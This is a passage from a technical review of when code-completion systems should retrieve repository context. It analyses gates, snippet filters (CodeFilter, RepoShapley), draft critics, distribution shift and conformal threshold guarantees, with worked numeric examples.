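|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, always | 72.02 | 100% | – | 75.91 | 100% | – |
| 1B, greedy | 71.04 | 18% | 69% | 74.50 | 19% | 61% |
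| 1B, threshold | 72.72 | 61% | 28% | 76.00 | 62% | 27% |
| 3B, always | 74.66 | 100% | – | 78.68 | 100% | – |
| 3B, greedy | 73.60 | 19% | 46% | 77.60 | 20% | 43% |
| 3B, threshold | 74.96 | 78% | 17% | 79.02 | 74% | 16% |

Greedy selection rarely retrieves because only about a third of the training examples were positive, and the request token usually needs a probability of around 50% to be the most likely one. Threshold selection gives slightly better code than always retrieving and saves between a sixth and slightly more than a quarter of the time. Greedy selection saves far more time but lowers edit similarity by 1.0 to 1.4 points.

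Those averages understate how much greedy selection can reduce accuracy. The 7B Repoformer with greedy selection matched the reference exactly on 56.0% of single lines, while StarCoderBase 7B, with no extra training, matched 59.4% when it always retrieved. On unit tests, the 1B Repoformer passed 24.0% of functions with greedy selection and 28.8% with threshold selection, while StarCoderBase 1B passed 25.7% with constant retrieval.

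Greedy selection may still suit a tool in which speed matters most, because the few searches it makes are well chosen. It kept half of the improvement that retrieval brings to the fine-tuned 1B model on chunks, and about 60% on CrossCodeLongEval's function bodies. Wu and colleagues do not report how often it retrieved on these tasks. If the rate was near the 18% to 20% seen on RepoEval, about a fifth of the searches produced at least half of the improvement.

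According to the paper's abstract, selective retrieval gives a speedup of as much as 70% without harming performance. But the figures of about 70% (69% with word-matching search, as in the table, and 71% with embeddings) come from greedy selection, which lowers accuracy. Thresholds between the two rules offer a better compromise. On function calls, a threshold of 0.4 roughly halved the 1B model's waiting time while quality stayed close to that of always retrieving. On the project's web page, *Selective Retrieval for Repository-Level Code Completion*, Wu, Ahmad and colleagues (2024) advertise a speedup of nearly 100%. That would fit the result at 0.4 if they mean speed rather than time saved, since halving the wait doubles the speed.

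### Are the abstentions right?

Wu and colleagues also directly checked the 1B model's decisions to skip retrieval. They counted a decision as right if the completion was already correct or if retrieval would not have improved it. They report that more than 80% of these decisions were right on every task, although the caption of the accompanying figure gives 78% for RepoEval's function bodies. The project's web page claims over 85%.

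A gate that skipped retrieval at random could come close to the 80% figure. The requests it skipped would benefit from retrieval about as often as requests in general. For the four base models that Wu and colleagues examined, retrieval improved at most about 20% of RepoEval's function calls, so random abstention would be right about 80% of the time. This is only an estimate, because the paper gives no such baseline. The true baseline for Repoformer may be lower, since the fine-tuned model makes better use of retrieved code and skipping retrieval would therefore be a mistake more often.

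For function bodies, the baseline depends heavily on the measure. Retrieval improved edit similarity for 35% of the function examples in the training data, so random abstention would be right 65% of the time. By unit tests, retrieval turned a failure into a pass for only 7% of StarCoderBase 1B's functions, so random abstention would be right 93% of the time. Repoformer's 78% is well above the first baseline and well below the second. The paper does not state which measure the 78% is based on. Edit similarity seems more likely, and in that case the gate did better than random abstention. Comparing its completion scores with those of a random gate gives better evidence of its skill than the 80% figure.

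The share of correct abstentions also does not measure how much the wrong ones reduce performance. With threshold selection, the 1B model skips retrieval for 39% of function calls. If a fifth of those decisions are wrong, about 8% of all function calls miss an improvement from retrieval.

Wu and colleagues then tested calibration by comparing the probability of the request token with how often retrieval improved the completion. The two agreed fairly well for single lines and function calls, where improvement was measured by edit similarity, but not for function bodies, especially when it was measured by unit tests. Wu and colleagues suggest that the training labels caused this, because the model learned to predict gains in edit similarity, which are far more common than newly passed tests. The threshold of 0.15 for function bodies therefore cannot be read as a 15% chance that retrieval will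 fix the code.

Better labels would require tests for a large share of the training functions, and many repositories lack such tests. Wu and colleagues also propose letting the model decide whether to retrieve several times during a long completion. For example, only the line in `order_total` that calls `to_cents` needs anything from another file, but Repoformer has to decide once for the whole function, before it starts writing.

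## Judging snippets after they have been retrieved

Repoformer decides whether to retrieve before any search has run, so it cannot judge the snippets themselves. Suppose a search at `to_cents(` would return ten snippets, including the helper's definition and a script that calls a similar helper with its arguments in a different order. A gate like Repoformer has to take all ten or none. A filter reads the snippets after they are retrieved and chooses which go into the prompt, so it can keep the definition and drop the script.

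The filter needs a search for every request it handles, and time to read the snippets. If *F*(*R*(*x*)) stands for the snippets it keeps, the retrieval benefit becomes

*B*(*x*) = *q*(*M*(*x*, *F*(*R*(*x*)))) − *q*(*M*(*x*)).

A perfect filter would discard every snippet when none would help, so retrieval could never break a working completion. The breakage rate *b* would be zero, and a search would be worthwhile whenever *uf* > *c*, where *u* is the chance of failure without retrieval, *f* is the chance that retrieval fixes a failure, and *c* is the gain in success rate needed to justify a search. A gate in front of a perfect filter could save time but not improve the code. Real filters make mistakes, some of which are hard to avoid. For example, an outdated definition looks just like a current one unless something in the text indicates its age.

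### One label per snippet

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Impact-driven Context Filtering For Cross-file Code Completion*, built a filter called CodeFilter, which labels each retrieved snippet as positive, neutral or negative. To make the training labels, they measured how much a snippet *c* changes the log-likelihood *L* of the missing code *Y*, given the current file *x*:

*S*(*c*) = [*L*(*Y* | *x*, *c*) − *L*(*Y* | *x*)] / *L*(*Y* | *x*)

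A snippet is positive if its score is above 10%, negative if it is below −5%, and neutral otherwise.

As printed, the formula has the wrong sign, because it divides by the logarithm of a probability, which is negative. Suppose the definition of `to_cents` raises the log-likelihood of the right arguments from −10 to −8, which makes them about seven times as probable. The printed score is 2 / (−10) = −20%, so the most useful snippet would get a negative label. Dividing by the absolute value of *L*(*Y* | *x*) gives +20% and a positive label, as intended. The pseudo-code repeats the error, and the paper links to no code that would show which sign the experiments used. They evidently used the right one, because keeping only the positive snippets improved the completions.

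Even with the right sign, the score is relative to the starting log-probability, so equal improvements can score differently. A rise from −40 to −38, which is more likely when the missing code is long, also makes that code seven times as probable but scores only 5%, so the snippet counts as neutral. A rise from −0.5 to −0.4 scores 20%, so the snippet counts as positive, but the probability of the right completion only rises from 61% to 67%. A model that always takes the most likely token would have written that completion either way.

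Li and colleagues scored the ten most similar snippets for each of RepoEval's function calls, using StarCoderBase 3B. They found that 15% of the snippets helped and 5.6% did harm, while the rest made little difference. About half of the requests had no helpful snippet at all. The harmful ones were concentrated in a fifth of the requests, with nearly three in each on average. The model then completed every call with different selections of snippets in the prompt:

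| Snippets in the prompt | Exact match |
|---|---|
| All ten | 47.27% |
| Positive only | 49.47% |
| All except neutral | 47.02% |
| All except negative | 49.96% |

Removing the harmful snippets, about one in 18, gained 2.7 points over adding all ten. Removing the neutral ones as well made almost no difference, so their main drawback is the space they take up. The labels in this test come from the reference completion, which a deployed filter does not have. For this model, knowing each snippet's separate effect therefore adds only about 2.7 points.

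To train the filter, Li and colleagues labelled more than 400,000 snippets from nearly 6,000 Python repositories and fine-tuned four models from the StarCoder and CodeLlama families. In use, the model first decides whether the current file is enough, much as Repoformer does. If it is not, the system retrieves ten snippets, and the model reads and labels them one by one. After each positive label, it decides again whether it has enough context. The same model that judges the snippets also writes the completion. This is somewhat circular, because the training labels are themselves based on a model's probabilities.

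With StarCoderBase 3B, the results on RepoEval were:

| System | Lines, exact match | Function calls, exact match | Function bodies, tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 46.6% | 39.1% | 22.4% |
| Always retrieve | 56.3% | 47.3% | 27.3% |
| Repoformer | 57.1% | 49.2% | 27.9% |
| CodeFilter | 60.5% | 50.6% | 29.7% |

Li and colleagues trained the version of Repoformer in this table on their own data, in which a request counts as needing retrieval if it has at least one positive snippet. CodeFilter did better than this version in most comparisons. It also cut the retrieved text in the prompt by about 80% compared with always retrieving, while Repoformer cut it by 30%.

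Fine-tuning accounts for part of CodeFilter's lead over the models that always retrieve. Without retrieval, the fine-tuned 3B model completed 41.2% of the calls exactly, 2 percentage points more than the original model. With its own filter, it reached 50.6%, slightly more than the original model achieved with the true labels.

A cleaner test passes the chosen snippets to a generator with no extra training. When the 3B CodeFilter chose the snippets, the unmodified CodeLlama 7B rose from 47.6% to 49.2% on function calls. CodeLlama 7B trained as its own filter reached 51.5%. The choice of snippets accounts for about 1.6 of the 3.9 points gained, or somewhat more if CodeLlama is a better filter than the smaller model.

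In that test the judge was a separate model, and how much it helped depended on the generator. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B gained 4.1 points and GPT-3.5 gained 2.1. DeepSeek-R1, which scored highest in the test, gained 0.15 points in exact match and lost 0.6 in edit similarity.

The strongest evidence for filtering over gating comes from function calls for which at least one retrieved snippet was harmful. StarCoderBase 7B completed 11.0% of these calls exactly without retrieval and 10.6% with all ten snippets, while the CodeFilter version completed 22.8%. Fine-tuning may again have helped, but these calls probably also had useful snippets, which a gate that declined to search would have missed.

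The judge also seems to need the code after the gap. When the models were given only the code before it, CodeFilter's lead over always retrieving shrank on function calls, from 3.9 to 0.6 points for CodeLlama 7B and from 3.3 to 2.6 for StarCoderBase 3B. Li and colleagues suggest that a model cannot easily tell whether a snippet will help when the purpose of the missing code is unclear.

CodeFilter's first decision, whether to search at all, saved searches but had little effect on accuracy. Exact match on function calls stayed between 50.2% and 50.6% whether the 3B model searched every time or only when it put the probability of needing more context above 30%. Compared with always retrieving, CodeFilter spent 22% to 41% less time on retrieval but 23% to 51% more on running the model. Completing a function call took 1.8 seconds instead of 3.4 when a single process handled searches, but the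 saving fell to 0.2 seconds with eight processes.

### Snippets that need each other

CodeFilter's training labels record the effect of each snippet on its own, but a prompt usually contains several. Suppose the shop's code is missing the call that charges a customer, `provider.charge({"amount": total, "currency": order.currency})`. One retrieved snippet comes from an interface, a class that lists the operations every payment provider must offer, and contains the line `def charge(self, request)`. Another comes from an implementation, the code that carries out the operation, and reads `request["amount"]` and `request["currency"]`.

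The interface gives the method's name but not the contents of a request. The implementation gives the contents, but if the chunk starts below the line with the method's name, the model cannot tell which call they belong to. Together, the two snippets contain the information the model needs to complete the code.

*RepoShapley* trains a filter on labels that are meant to capture such effects. It defines the value of a set of snippets *S* as the average gain in log-likelihood per token of the missing code:

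*v*(*S*) = [log *p*(*Y* | *x*, *S*) − log *p*(*Y* | *x*)] / |*Y*|

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides the value of a whole group among its members. Imagine adding the *K* retrieved snippets to the prompt one at a time. The Shapley value of snippet *i* is the amount it adds on arrival, averaged over every possible order:

φ*ᵢ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*K* − |*S*| − 1)! / *K*!] · [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

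The sum runs over all sets *S* that do not contain *i*. Suppose the interface alone is worth 0.1, the implementation alone −0.1, and the two together 0.9. There are only two possible orders:

| Order | Interface adds | Implementation adds |
|---|---|---|
| Interface first | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Implementation first | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **0.55** | **0.35** |

The two values add up to 0.9, the worth of the pair. Judging each snippet alone would give no reason to keep the implementation, even though its Shapley value is clearly positive.

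With ten snippets there are 1,024 possible sets, too many to score with the code model for every training example. RepoShapley therefore scores each snippet only by itself, which gives Δ*ᵢ* = *v*({*i*}), and estimates the value of every larger set with a simple formula that it calls a surrogate game:

*v*(*S*) ≈ σ(β · Σ Δ*ᵢ*) − ½, where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*)) and β = 1

The function σ flattens as the sum grows, so the surrogate accounts for redundancy: a fifth helpful snippet adds less than the first. Computing the surrogate's exact Shapley values takes almost no time.

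However, the surrogate cannot represent snippets that depend on each other. Its value depends only on the sum of the separate scores, so a snippet that does harm alone does harm in every set. In the example, the surrogate values the pair at 0 instead of 0.9, and gives the interface a Shapley value of 0.025 and the implementation −0.025. It also always ranks snippets in the order of their separate scores, so ranking them doesn't require the Shapley calculation.

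Only the last step, a check against real output, can show that snippets work well together. RepoShapley forms about 18 candidate sets per training example, including the best-ranked snippet, the best two and so on, as well as pairs and triples from the top three. The code model completes the gap with each set, and the set whose output has the highest edit similarity determines which snippets get a "keep" label. If that set does no better than the current file alone, the example trains the model not to search. Choosing the best of so many attempts in hindsight also rewards snippets that improved the output by chance.

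In use, one fine-tuned model decides whether to search, reads all ten snippets together, marks each as keep or drop, and writes the completion. The judge is again the generator, and a frozen copy of the model from before this training produced the labels. For StarCoderBase 1B, *RepoShapley* reports these results on RepoEval:

| System | Lines, exact match | Function calls, exact match | Function bodies, tests passed | Time per request |
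|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always retrieve | 52.3% | 44.2% | 25.6% | – |
| Repoformer | 54.7% | 45.7% | 28.5% | 661 ms |
| CodeFilter | 57.2% | 48.4% | 31.1% | 947 ms |
| RepoShapley | 61.3% | 53.6% | 35.8% | 1,053 ms |
| RepoShapley, searching every time | 61.3% | 52.2% | – | 1,462 ms |

When a filter follows the search, deciding whether to search mainly saves time, as it does with CodeFilter. In the last row, searching every time took 39% longer, made no difference to line completion and lowered exact matches on function calls by 1.5 points.

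The check against real output appears essential. When the labels came from the surrogate's Shapley values alone, exact matches on lines fell to 38.5%, below the 43.1% that the original model scored without retrieval.

It is less clear that Shapley values are responsible for the improvement over CodeFilter. Replacing them with the snippets' separate scores when forming the candidate sets reportedly lowered the edit similarity of the chosen sets from 82.8 to 74.2. But according to the printed formulas, both methods rank the snippets identically, so this difference must have some other cause. The lead over CodeFilter is also surprisingly even, between about 3.5 and 5.6 points for every model, task and measure when the code after the gap is available. If the lead came from interactions between snippets, it would probably vary more and be largest where the evidence is spread over several snippets.

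RepoShapley can also select snippets for other generators. With its selections, GPT-5's exact-match rate on function calls rose from 55.9% to 60.2%, and DeepSeek-R1's from 51.6% to 59.0%. CodeFilter's selections had barely helped DeepSeek-R1 on the same benchmark. The two studies divided the repositories into chunks differently, so the filters may not account for the whole difference.

### Uncertainty about different kinds of source

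In July 2026, Sah and colleagues introduced OpenCoder, which estimates uncertainty for three kinds of retrieved material: information about the project's own functions, other repository code, and similar examples. Each item gets the score

similarity × source weight × (1 − 0.5*u*),

where *u* here is the item's uncertainty, from 0 to 1, and the source weight reflects how useful that kind of material should be for the current step. With equal weights, an item with a similarity of 0.8 and maximum uncertainty scores 0.40, below an item with a similarity of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 0.1, which scores 0.475. OpenCoder keeps the best 70% of items from each source, merges them and puts at most ten in the prompt. Because this cut is relative, the system still keeps most of what it retrieved when all of it is poor.

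The paper does not give the formula for an item's uncertainty, so it is unclear whether the generator or a separate component scores the items. For the project's own functions, the uncertainty score identified wrongly retrieved items fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.74 in tests with GPT-4o mini and 0.79 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The score cannot recover a function that the search missed.

The ten-task test of these sources gives no basis for a fixed ranking, because none of the effects was statistically significant. Adding information about the project's functions raised GPT-4o mini's pass rate by 8.3 points and lowered Gemini's by 5.0. Adding similar code lowered GPT-4o mini's pass rate by 8.3 points and Gemini's by 1.7. Adding other repository code did not change GPT-4o mini's pass rate and lowered Gemini's by 1.7 points.

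OpenCoder also tests five drafts by running them and repairs the code if none passes, so its gains over plain retrieval may not come from its uncertainty scores. On 32 tasks with GPT-4o mini, its final answer was correct 78.1% of the time, compared with 56.3% for plain retrieval. A control that tested and repaired drafts in the same way, but did not filter by uncertainty, also reached 78.1%. With Gemini, the control reached 84.4% and OpenCoder 78.1%, though the difference could be due to chance.

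On ten further tasks, only part of the repository was available. With GPT-4o mini, the control solved all ten and OpenCoder solved four. Sah and colleagues suggest that filtering can remove useful alternatives when the evidence is incomplete.

### Judging the draft

A completion tool rarely has tests to judge a draft by. CARD, the system in *A Lightweight Framework for Adaptive Retrieval In Code Completion With Critique Model*, instead uses a small critic, a collection of decision trees that predicts a draft's edit similarity to the unknown reference. Its 13 inputs are the draft's length and summaries of the generator's token probabilities and entropies, such as the minimum, maximum and average. The critic was trained on 250,000 completions of public Python code. Training takes seconds, and scoring a draft takes about a millisecond.

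The critic predicts a quality score for each draft, and if the score is below a threshold, the system searches and writes another draft. When the system stops searching, the critic compares the scores and can return an earlier draft if the retrieved code seems to have made a later one worse. The critic can therefore reject the combined result of a whole search, but it does not score individual snippets.

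On RepoEval's single-line completion task, CodeLlama 7B with one search per request matched the reference exactly 52.3% of the time. CARD reached 52.6% while searching for only 79% of requests. With four searches per request, the exact-match rate was 54.1%, while CARD reached 54.3% with an average of 2.2 searches.

Most of the gain in quality came from choosing between drafts. With DeepSeek-Coder 7B and up to two searches, average edit similarity on single lines was:

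| Method | Edit similarity |
|---|---|
| Always search twice | 74.30 |
| Critic only decides whether to search again | 74.40 |
| Critic only chooses the best draft | 75.04 |
| Critic does both | 74.97 |

Choosing between finished drafts gained 0.74 points, while deciding whether to search again gained only 0.10. The critic has more information when choosing between drafts, because it can compare drafts written with different context. Choosing between drafts also takes more time, because the system has to write them all first.

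In a test on eight newer projects in four programming languages, with at most one search per request, CARD used retrieved code for 67% of requests and reduced waiting time by only 16%. The saving was modest because every request still had to wait for a first draft and the search running alongside it.

CARD's critic is a separate program, but it judges each draft using only information from the generator's own probabilities. If an outdated snippet leads the generator to write a wrong call with high confidence, the critic will probably approve it. The critic was also trained only on drafts written without retrieved code, although it has to judge drafts written with retrieved code.

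The critic predicts the quality of a draft, not the benefit of a search, so its training labels do not depend on the retriever. The share of requests that triggered a search hardly changed when *A Lightweight Framework for Adaptive Retrieval In Code Completion With Critique Model* replaced word matching with either of two embedding models. Changing the generator had a larger effect. The training drafts came from CodeLlama 7B and DeepSeek-Coder 7B, and the critic worked about as well with other models from those two families. With three StarCoder2 models, it underestimated draft quality and triggered a first search on 96% to 97% of requests, which made the system hardly selective. The paper advises refitting the critic for each new generator.

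## Why a threshold set on one body of code can fail on another

CARD searched for nearly every request when evaluating drafts from StarCoder2, because its critic was trained on output from other models. Any gate can fail similarly. Its developers choose the threshold using one set of requests, one generator, one retriever and one level of search overhead, and programmers then use the gate where some of these differ. When that happens, the score may rank requests in the wrong order, which changing the threshold cannot fix, or the ranking may still be right but the threshold too high or too low.

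### What can change

Let *Z* be 1 if retrieval improves the completion of a request *x*, and 0 otherwise. *Shift Happens* (2021), a paper on adjusting classifiers to new data, gives the usual names for the ways the joint distribution of *x* and *Z* can change. Under covariate shift, the mix of requests changes, but the chance that a given request benefits, P(*Z* = 1 | *x*), does not. Under prior probability shift, also called label shift, the share of requests that benefit changes, but the requests that benefit look the same as before, and so do those that don't. Under concept shift, P(*Z* = 1 | *x*) itself changes. A gate also depends on the resources a search uses, which are not part of the data.

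Suppose a company installs a completion tool whose developers tuned the gate on public Python projects. Where public code has `requests.get(url)`, the company's programmers call their own framework with `gateway.fetch(route, scope)`. The gate would need no adjustment if its score were the exact probability that each request benefits from retrieval, but a real score can give the same number to requests with different chances of benefiting. Suppose that a score of 0.3 covers both familiar library calls, of which 10% benefit, and calls to unfamiliar frameworks, of which 70% do. In the public code, two thirds of the requests with this score are familiar calls, so 30% benefit and the score looks calibrated. In the company's code, five sixths are framework calls, so 60% benefit. If 40% of the requests scored 0.4 benefit in both places, the company's requests scored 0.3 benefit more often than those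 scored 0.4, so the new inputs have made the ranking wrong as well as the threshold.

They can also change how often the gate searches. In *Retrieval as a Decision*, Wang and colleagues set the threshold to produce a chosen retrieval rate. For a rate of 30%, they set it at the uncertainty that 30% of the development questions exceed. If the framework makes the model unsure about most calls, the gate will search for far more than 30% of the company's requests.

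If only the share of requests that benefit from retrieval changes, the ranking stays the same. For example, a team might split its large files into small modules, so that more calls need a definition from another file, although each kind of call looks the same as before. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) uses the medical example of an outbreak that makes a disease more common, so a doctor should suspect it more readily in a patient with the same symptoms.

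The relation between request and benefit changes when the same request, with the same code around the gap, gains more or less from a search than it used to. An index that has fallen behind the repository has this effect, and so does a new retriever. In their *CARET* study, Wang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B without retrieval, with the word-matching retriever BM25, and with DraCo, which follows data flow to the relevant definitions. The exact-match rates were:

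| Retrieved context | CrossCodeEval | RepoEval function calls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1% | 25.3% |
| BM25 | 14.6% | 35.4% |
| DraCo | 30.6% | 25.5% |

On RepoEval's function calls, searching with BM25 added 10 points. A team that tuned a gate there and then switched from BM25 to DraCo would be running searches that added almost nothing on average. On CrossCodeEval, the same switch would roughly triple the gain from searching.

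A new generator can even reverse the average effect of retrieval. Adding both kinds of retrieved code to the prompt raised the 1.3B model's exact-match rate on RepoEval's single lines from 28.0% to 34.3%, but lowered that of DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B from 31.3% to 27.0%. Stronger models may also need fewer searches. *BalanceRAG* (Jia, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tuned question-answering gates for eight models to the same error limits. The strongest models produced more than 60% of their accepted answers without retrieval, compared with 25% to 30% for the weakest.

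A new retriever usually finds some things that the old one missed and misses some that the old one found, which changes how requests rank by their chance of benefiting from retrieval. If it instead failed more often on all requests alike, every chance would shrink in the same proportion and the ranking would stay the same. A filter that reads the retrieved code is partly protected, because its input includes what the new retriever returned. Li and colleagues replaced CodeFilter's word-matching retriever with UniXcoder embeddings and concluded that the filter still worked.

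A change in search time or in the harm done by mistakes only moves the threshold. If a company moves its search index from the programmer's laptop to a distant server, each search takes longer, and the expected benefit has to be larger to justify the wait. *Learning When to Remember* (2026) describes a controller that decides whether a coding agent should use notes from earlier debugging. The controller penalises using a wrong note more heavily than missing a useful one, but a team that reviews every change carefully might prefer a smaller difference between the two penalties.

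### The same score when more requests benefit

Bayes' rule gives the size of the correction when only the share of requests that benefit from retrieval changes. Suppose 300 of 1,000 calibration requests benefit. The gate gives 100 requests a score of 0.20, and since it is calibrated, 20 of these benefit and 80 do not. So 20 of the 300 requests that benefit have this score, as do 80 of the 700 that do not.

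In a project where 800 of 1,000 requests benefit from retrieval, if the scores within each group are distributed as before, about 53 of the 800 will score 0.20 (800 × 20/300), and so will about 23 of the other 200 (200 × 80/700). Of these 76 requests, 70% benefit, so a score of 0.20 now corresponds to a 70% chance of benefiting rather than 20%.

In general, if the share of benefiting requests rises from π to π′, the odds of benefit (the probability divided by one minus the probability) change by a constant factor:

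new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

Here the factor is 4 / 0.43 = 9.3, which raises odds of 0.25 (a probability of 20%) to 2.33 (70%). A gate that keeps its threshold of 0.20 will therefore skip the search for requests that score just below 0.20, although nearly 70% of them would benefit. If a search is still worthwhile at a 20% chance of benefit, the threshold on the old score should fall to about 0.026.

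The factor is the same for every request, so it changes neither the order nor the AUROC. A test of ranking alone would not reveal the problem.

One of the correction's two assumptions is that the old probabilities were accurate. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) calls any such adjustment unjustified when a classifier's probabilities are poor. Repoformer's probabilities were fairly accurate for single lines and function calls but not for whole functions, so one could try the correction on lines and calls only.

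The other assumption, that only the share of requests that benefit has changed, is harder to meet. Requests that don't benefit are either completions that were right anyway or failures that no search can fix. CrossCodeEval excludes cases that a small model could complete from the current file. This raises the share that benefits, but it also removes many of the easy completions from the rest. The remaining failures look more like requests that need a search than the easy completions did, so the ranking gets worse too.

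### Guarantees without a model of the data

Conformal methods guarantee a limit on errors without assuming that the scores are calibrated or that the data follow any particular distribution. They use held-out cases to set a cutoff that a new case will pass with a stated probability. For a gate, one could take 99 past requests that benefited from retrieval and use the tenth-lowest score among them as the threshold. If the next request that would benefit comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 scores. It therefore has a 10% chance of falling below the threshold, even if the scores predict benefit poorly. Poor scores do make the gate less useful, since with random scores it would retrieve for about 90% of all requests.

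*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) extended such guarantees to many other error rates, including those that do not rise or fall steadily with the threshold. The procedure tests each candidate threshold on calibration data and keeps only those for which the data rule out too high an error rate.

Suppose a team wants to limit how often its gate skips a search that would have helped. It takes 1,000 requests from existing code and completes each one with and without retrieval. With a threshold fixed in advance, the gate would skip the search for 500 of them, and retrieval would have improved 60 of these 500. The observed rate of missed benefits is 12%, but the sample may have been lucky. Hoeffding's inequality limits the luck. With probability at least 1 − δ,

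true rate ≤ observed rate + √(ln(1/δ) / (2*n*)).

For *n* = 500 and δ = 0.1, the last term is √(2.303 / 1,000), or 4.8 percentage points, so the team can be 90% confident that the true rate is at most 16.8%. For yes-or-no outcomes, an exact calculation with the binomial distribution gives a tighter limit, here about 14.1%. Angelopoulos and colleagues use the exact calculation for classifiers that may decline to answer.

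The 90% confidence level applies to one threshold. A team that tries 20 and keeps the one that looks best is more likely to choose one that passed by chance. If all 20 had an unacceptable error rate and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Real thresholds skip retrieval for many of the same requests, so the chance would be lower, but still above 10%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of thresholds. With δ = 0.1/20, the margin for 500 skipped searches grows from 4.8 to 7.3 points, and the limit from 16.8% to 19.3%. *CP-Agent* (2026), which describes an agent for programming contests, divides δ by the number of decision steps as well.

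The team can avoid the correction by testing thresholds in an order it chooses before looking at the calibration data. It could start with a threshold at which the gate skips few searches and raise it step by step until a test fails. Each test can then use the full 10%. Even at the first threshold, the gate must skip enough searches to provide evidence. In their experiment with an image classifier that could decline to answer, Angelopoulos and colleagues excluded thresholds that left fewer than 25 cases to check.

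Jia and colleagues applied *Learn then Test* to retrieval. Their system answers a question without retrieval if the model's confidence passes a threshold. Otherwise it retrieves text and tries again, and it gives no answer if confidence is still below a second threshold. The method chooses both thresholds together to limit the error rate among the answers given and, if desired, the share of questions that trigger a search. With Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA and an error limit of 15%, a 20% cap on searches cut the share of questions answered with retrieval from 36% to 17%, while the number of correct answers fell only from 2,738 to 2,692. The guarantee on errors does not limit how often the system skips retrieval that would have helped.

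All these guarantees assume that calibration requests and later requests are drawn independently from the same distribution. *KMM-CP* (2026), which relaxes this assumption, calls it "rarely realistic in practice". The guarantees can fail when the share of requests that benefit from retrieval changes, as in the earlier example. Suppose that 300 of the team's 1,000 requests benefited, and that the gate wrongly skipped retrieval for 60 of them and rightly skipped it for 440 of the other 700. With the same error rates in a project where 800 of 1,000 requests benefit, the gate would wrongly skip 160 searches and rightly skip about 126. Of the skipped searches, 56% would have helped, although the calculated limit was 16.8%.

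The conformal threshold still works after this change. It limits the share of benefiting requests that the gate misses, and that share is 20% in both projects because benefiting requests look the same in both. A new retriever or framework could invalidate either guarantee.

### CodeRefuser and its test of transfer

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation*, applied *Learn then Test* to answer abstention. Their system, CodeRefuser, decides whether a model should refuse a programming task altogether. The criterion is the chance that *k* attempts would all fail. If *c* of *n* sampled programs pass the tests, an estimate of this chance is

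H@*k* = C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* programs from *n*. Zhou and colleagues set *k* to 3 and the limit to 0.2. The model should therefore refuse a task that it solves in fewer than about 42% of attempts, since 0.58³ is roughly 0.2.

CodeRefuser has no trustworthy tests when it is in use, so the model writes 64 programs and 64 tests for each task. CodeRefuser runs the programs on the tests and groups the programs that give identical outputs. One version accepts the task if a single group contains a large enough share of the programs. Another accepts it if the semantic entropy of the groups is low enough.

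Correct programs can behave differently on a bad test. If the task is to compute the *n*th Fibonacci number, one correct program may report an error for *n* = −1, another may return 0, and a third may call itself until it crashes. CodeRefuser therefore discards tests on which too many programs fail, and then those with the most varied outputs. It limits how many tests the second step can remove, because varied outputs can also mean that the model does not know the solution. It sets these limits and the final threshold together, by calibrating on tasks with real tests.

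Zhou and colleagues tested four models on HumanEval and MBPP, two public collections of short Python problems. They measured precision, the share of refused tasks that the model should indeed have refused. For the version based on group size, the results on HumanEval were:

| Model | Best earlier method | CodeRefuser | CodeRefuser, calibrated on MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 49.3% | 72.0% | 66.7% |
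| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 24.3% | 73.3% | 40.6% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 77.9% | 91.7% | 91.5% |
| WizardCoder 33B | 40.9% | 61.4% | 72.1% |

Filtering the tests mattered most for Qwen, whose precision was only 44.4% without it. Scores that don't run the code did much worse. To stay within the risk limit on MBPP with Qwen, a rule based on token probabilities had to refuse more than 80% of the tasks, while CodeRefuser had to refuse about 30%. But CodeRefuser uses 64 programs and 64 tests per task, which would make it far too slow for deciding whether a completion tool should search.

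The guarantee also limits only the average risk over all tasks, with each refused task counted as zero, although Zhou and colleagues present it as a limit on the risk of each accepted task. Suppose the system refuses 50 of 100 tasks, and the other 50 have an average H@3 of 0.4. The average over all 100 is 0.2, which meets a limit of 0.2, but the average for the accepted tasks is twice that limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues count errors only among the cases that a classifier answers, and *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation* (2025) does the same for code. The choice matters equally for a retrieval gate, where the 60 missed benefits in the example are 12% of the skipped searches but only 6% of all requests.

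Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee requires calibration and test tasks from the same distribution. They reply that rules calibrated on MBPP worked on HumanEval without a significant decline (last column of the table). That is true for CodeLlama, and precision rose for WizardCoder. For Qwen, precision fell from 73% to 41%, which is hard to call insignificant, though it remained above the best earlier method.

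The two collections are very alike, which limits how much the other three results prove. *Structured Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Code Generation* (2023) describes both as function-level Python benchmarks and uses worked examples from MBPP in its prompts for HumanEval. In *PythonSaga* (2024), five annotators sorted the problems by topic and difficulty. The same five basic topics, such as mathematics and control flow, accounted for 72.1% of HumanEval and 77.3% of MBPP. The annotators rated 84.8% of HumanEval and 89.6% of MBPP as easy, and 14 programming topics were missing altogether. The scores that Zhou and colleagues publish also imply that DeepSeek-Coder should refuse about the same share of tasks in each collection, roughly 36%. This estimate comes from the scores of earlier methods that evidently refused every task.

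*MultiPL-E* (2022), which translated both collections into other programming languages, found MBPP easier for 51 of 57 combinations of model and language. *MHPP* (2024) reports that 65.4% of MBPP's test problems had leaked onto public websites, so models may have memorized some of the solutions. Despite these differences, the experiment tested only a mild shift, in one direction. The language and the type of task stayed the same, and no problem depended on other files. The results give little reason to expect a rule calibrated on public code to work in a company's repository, and Qwen's result suggests that even small changes can cause problems.

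### Repairing the gate

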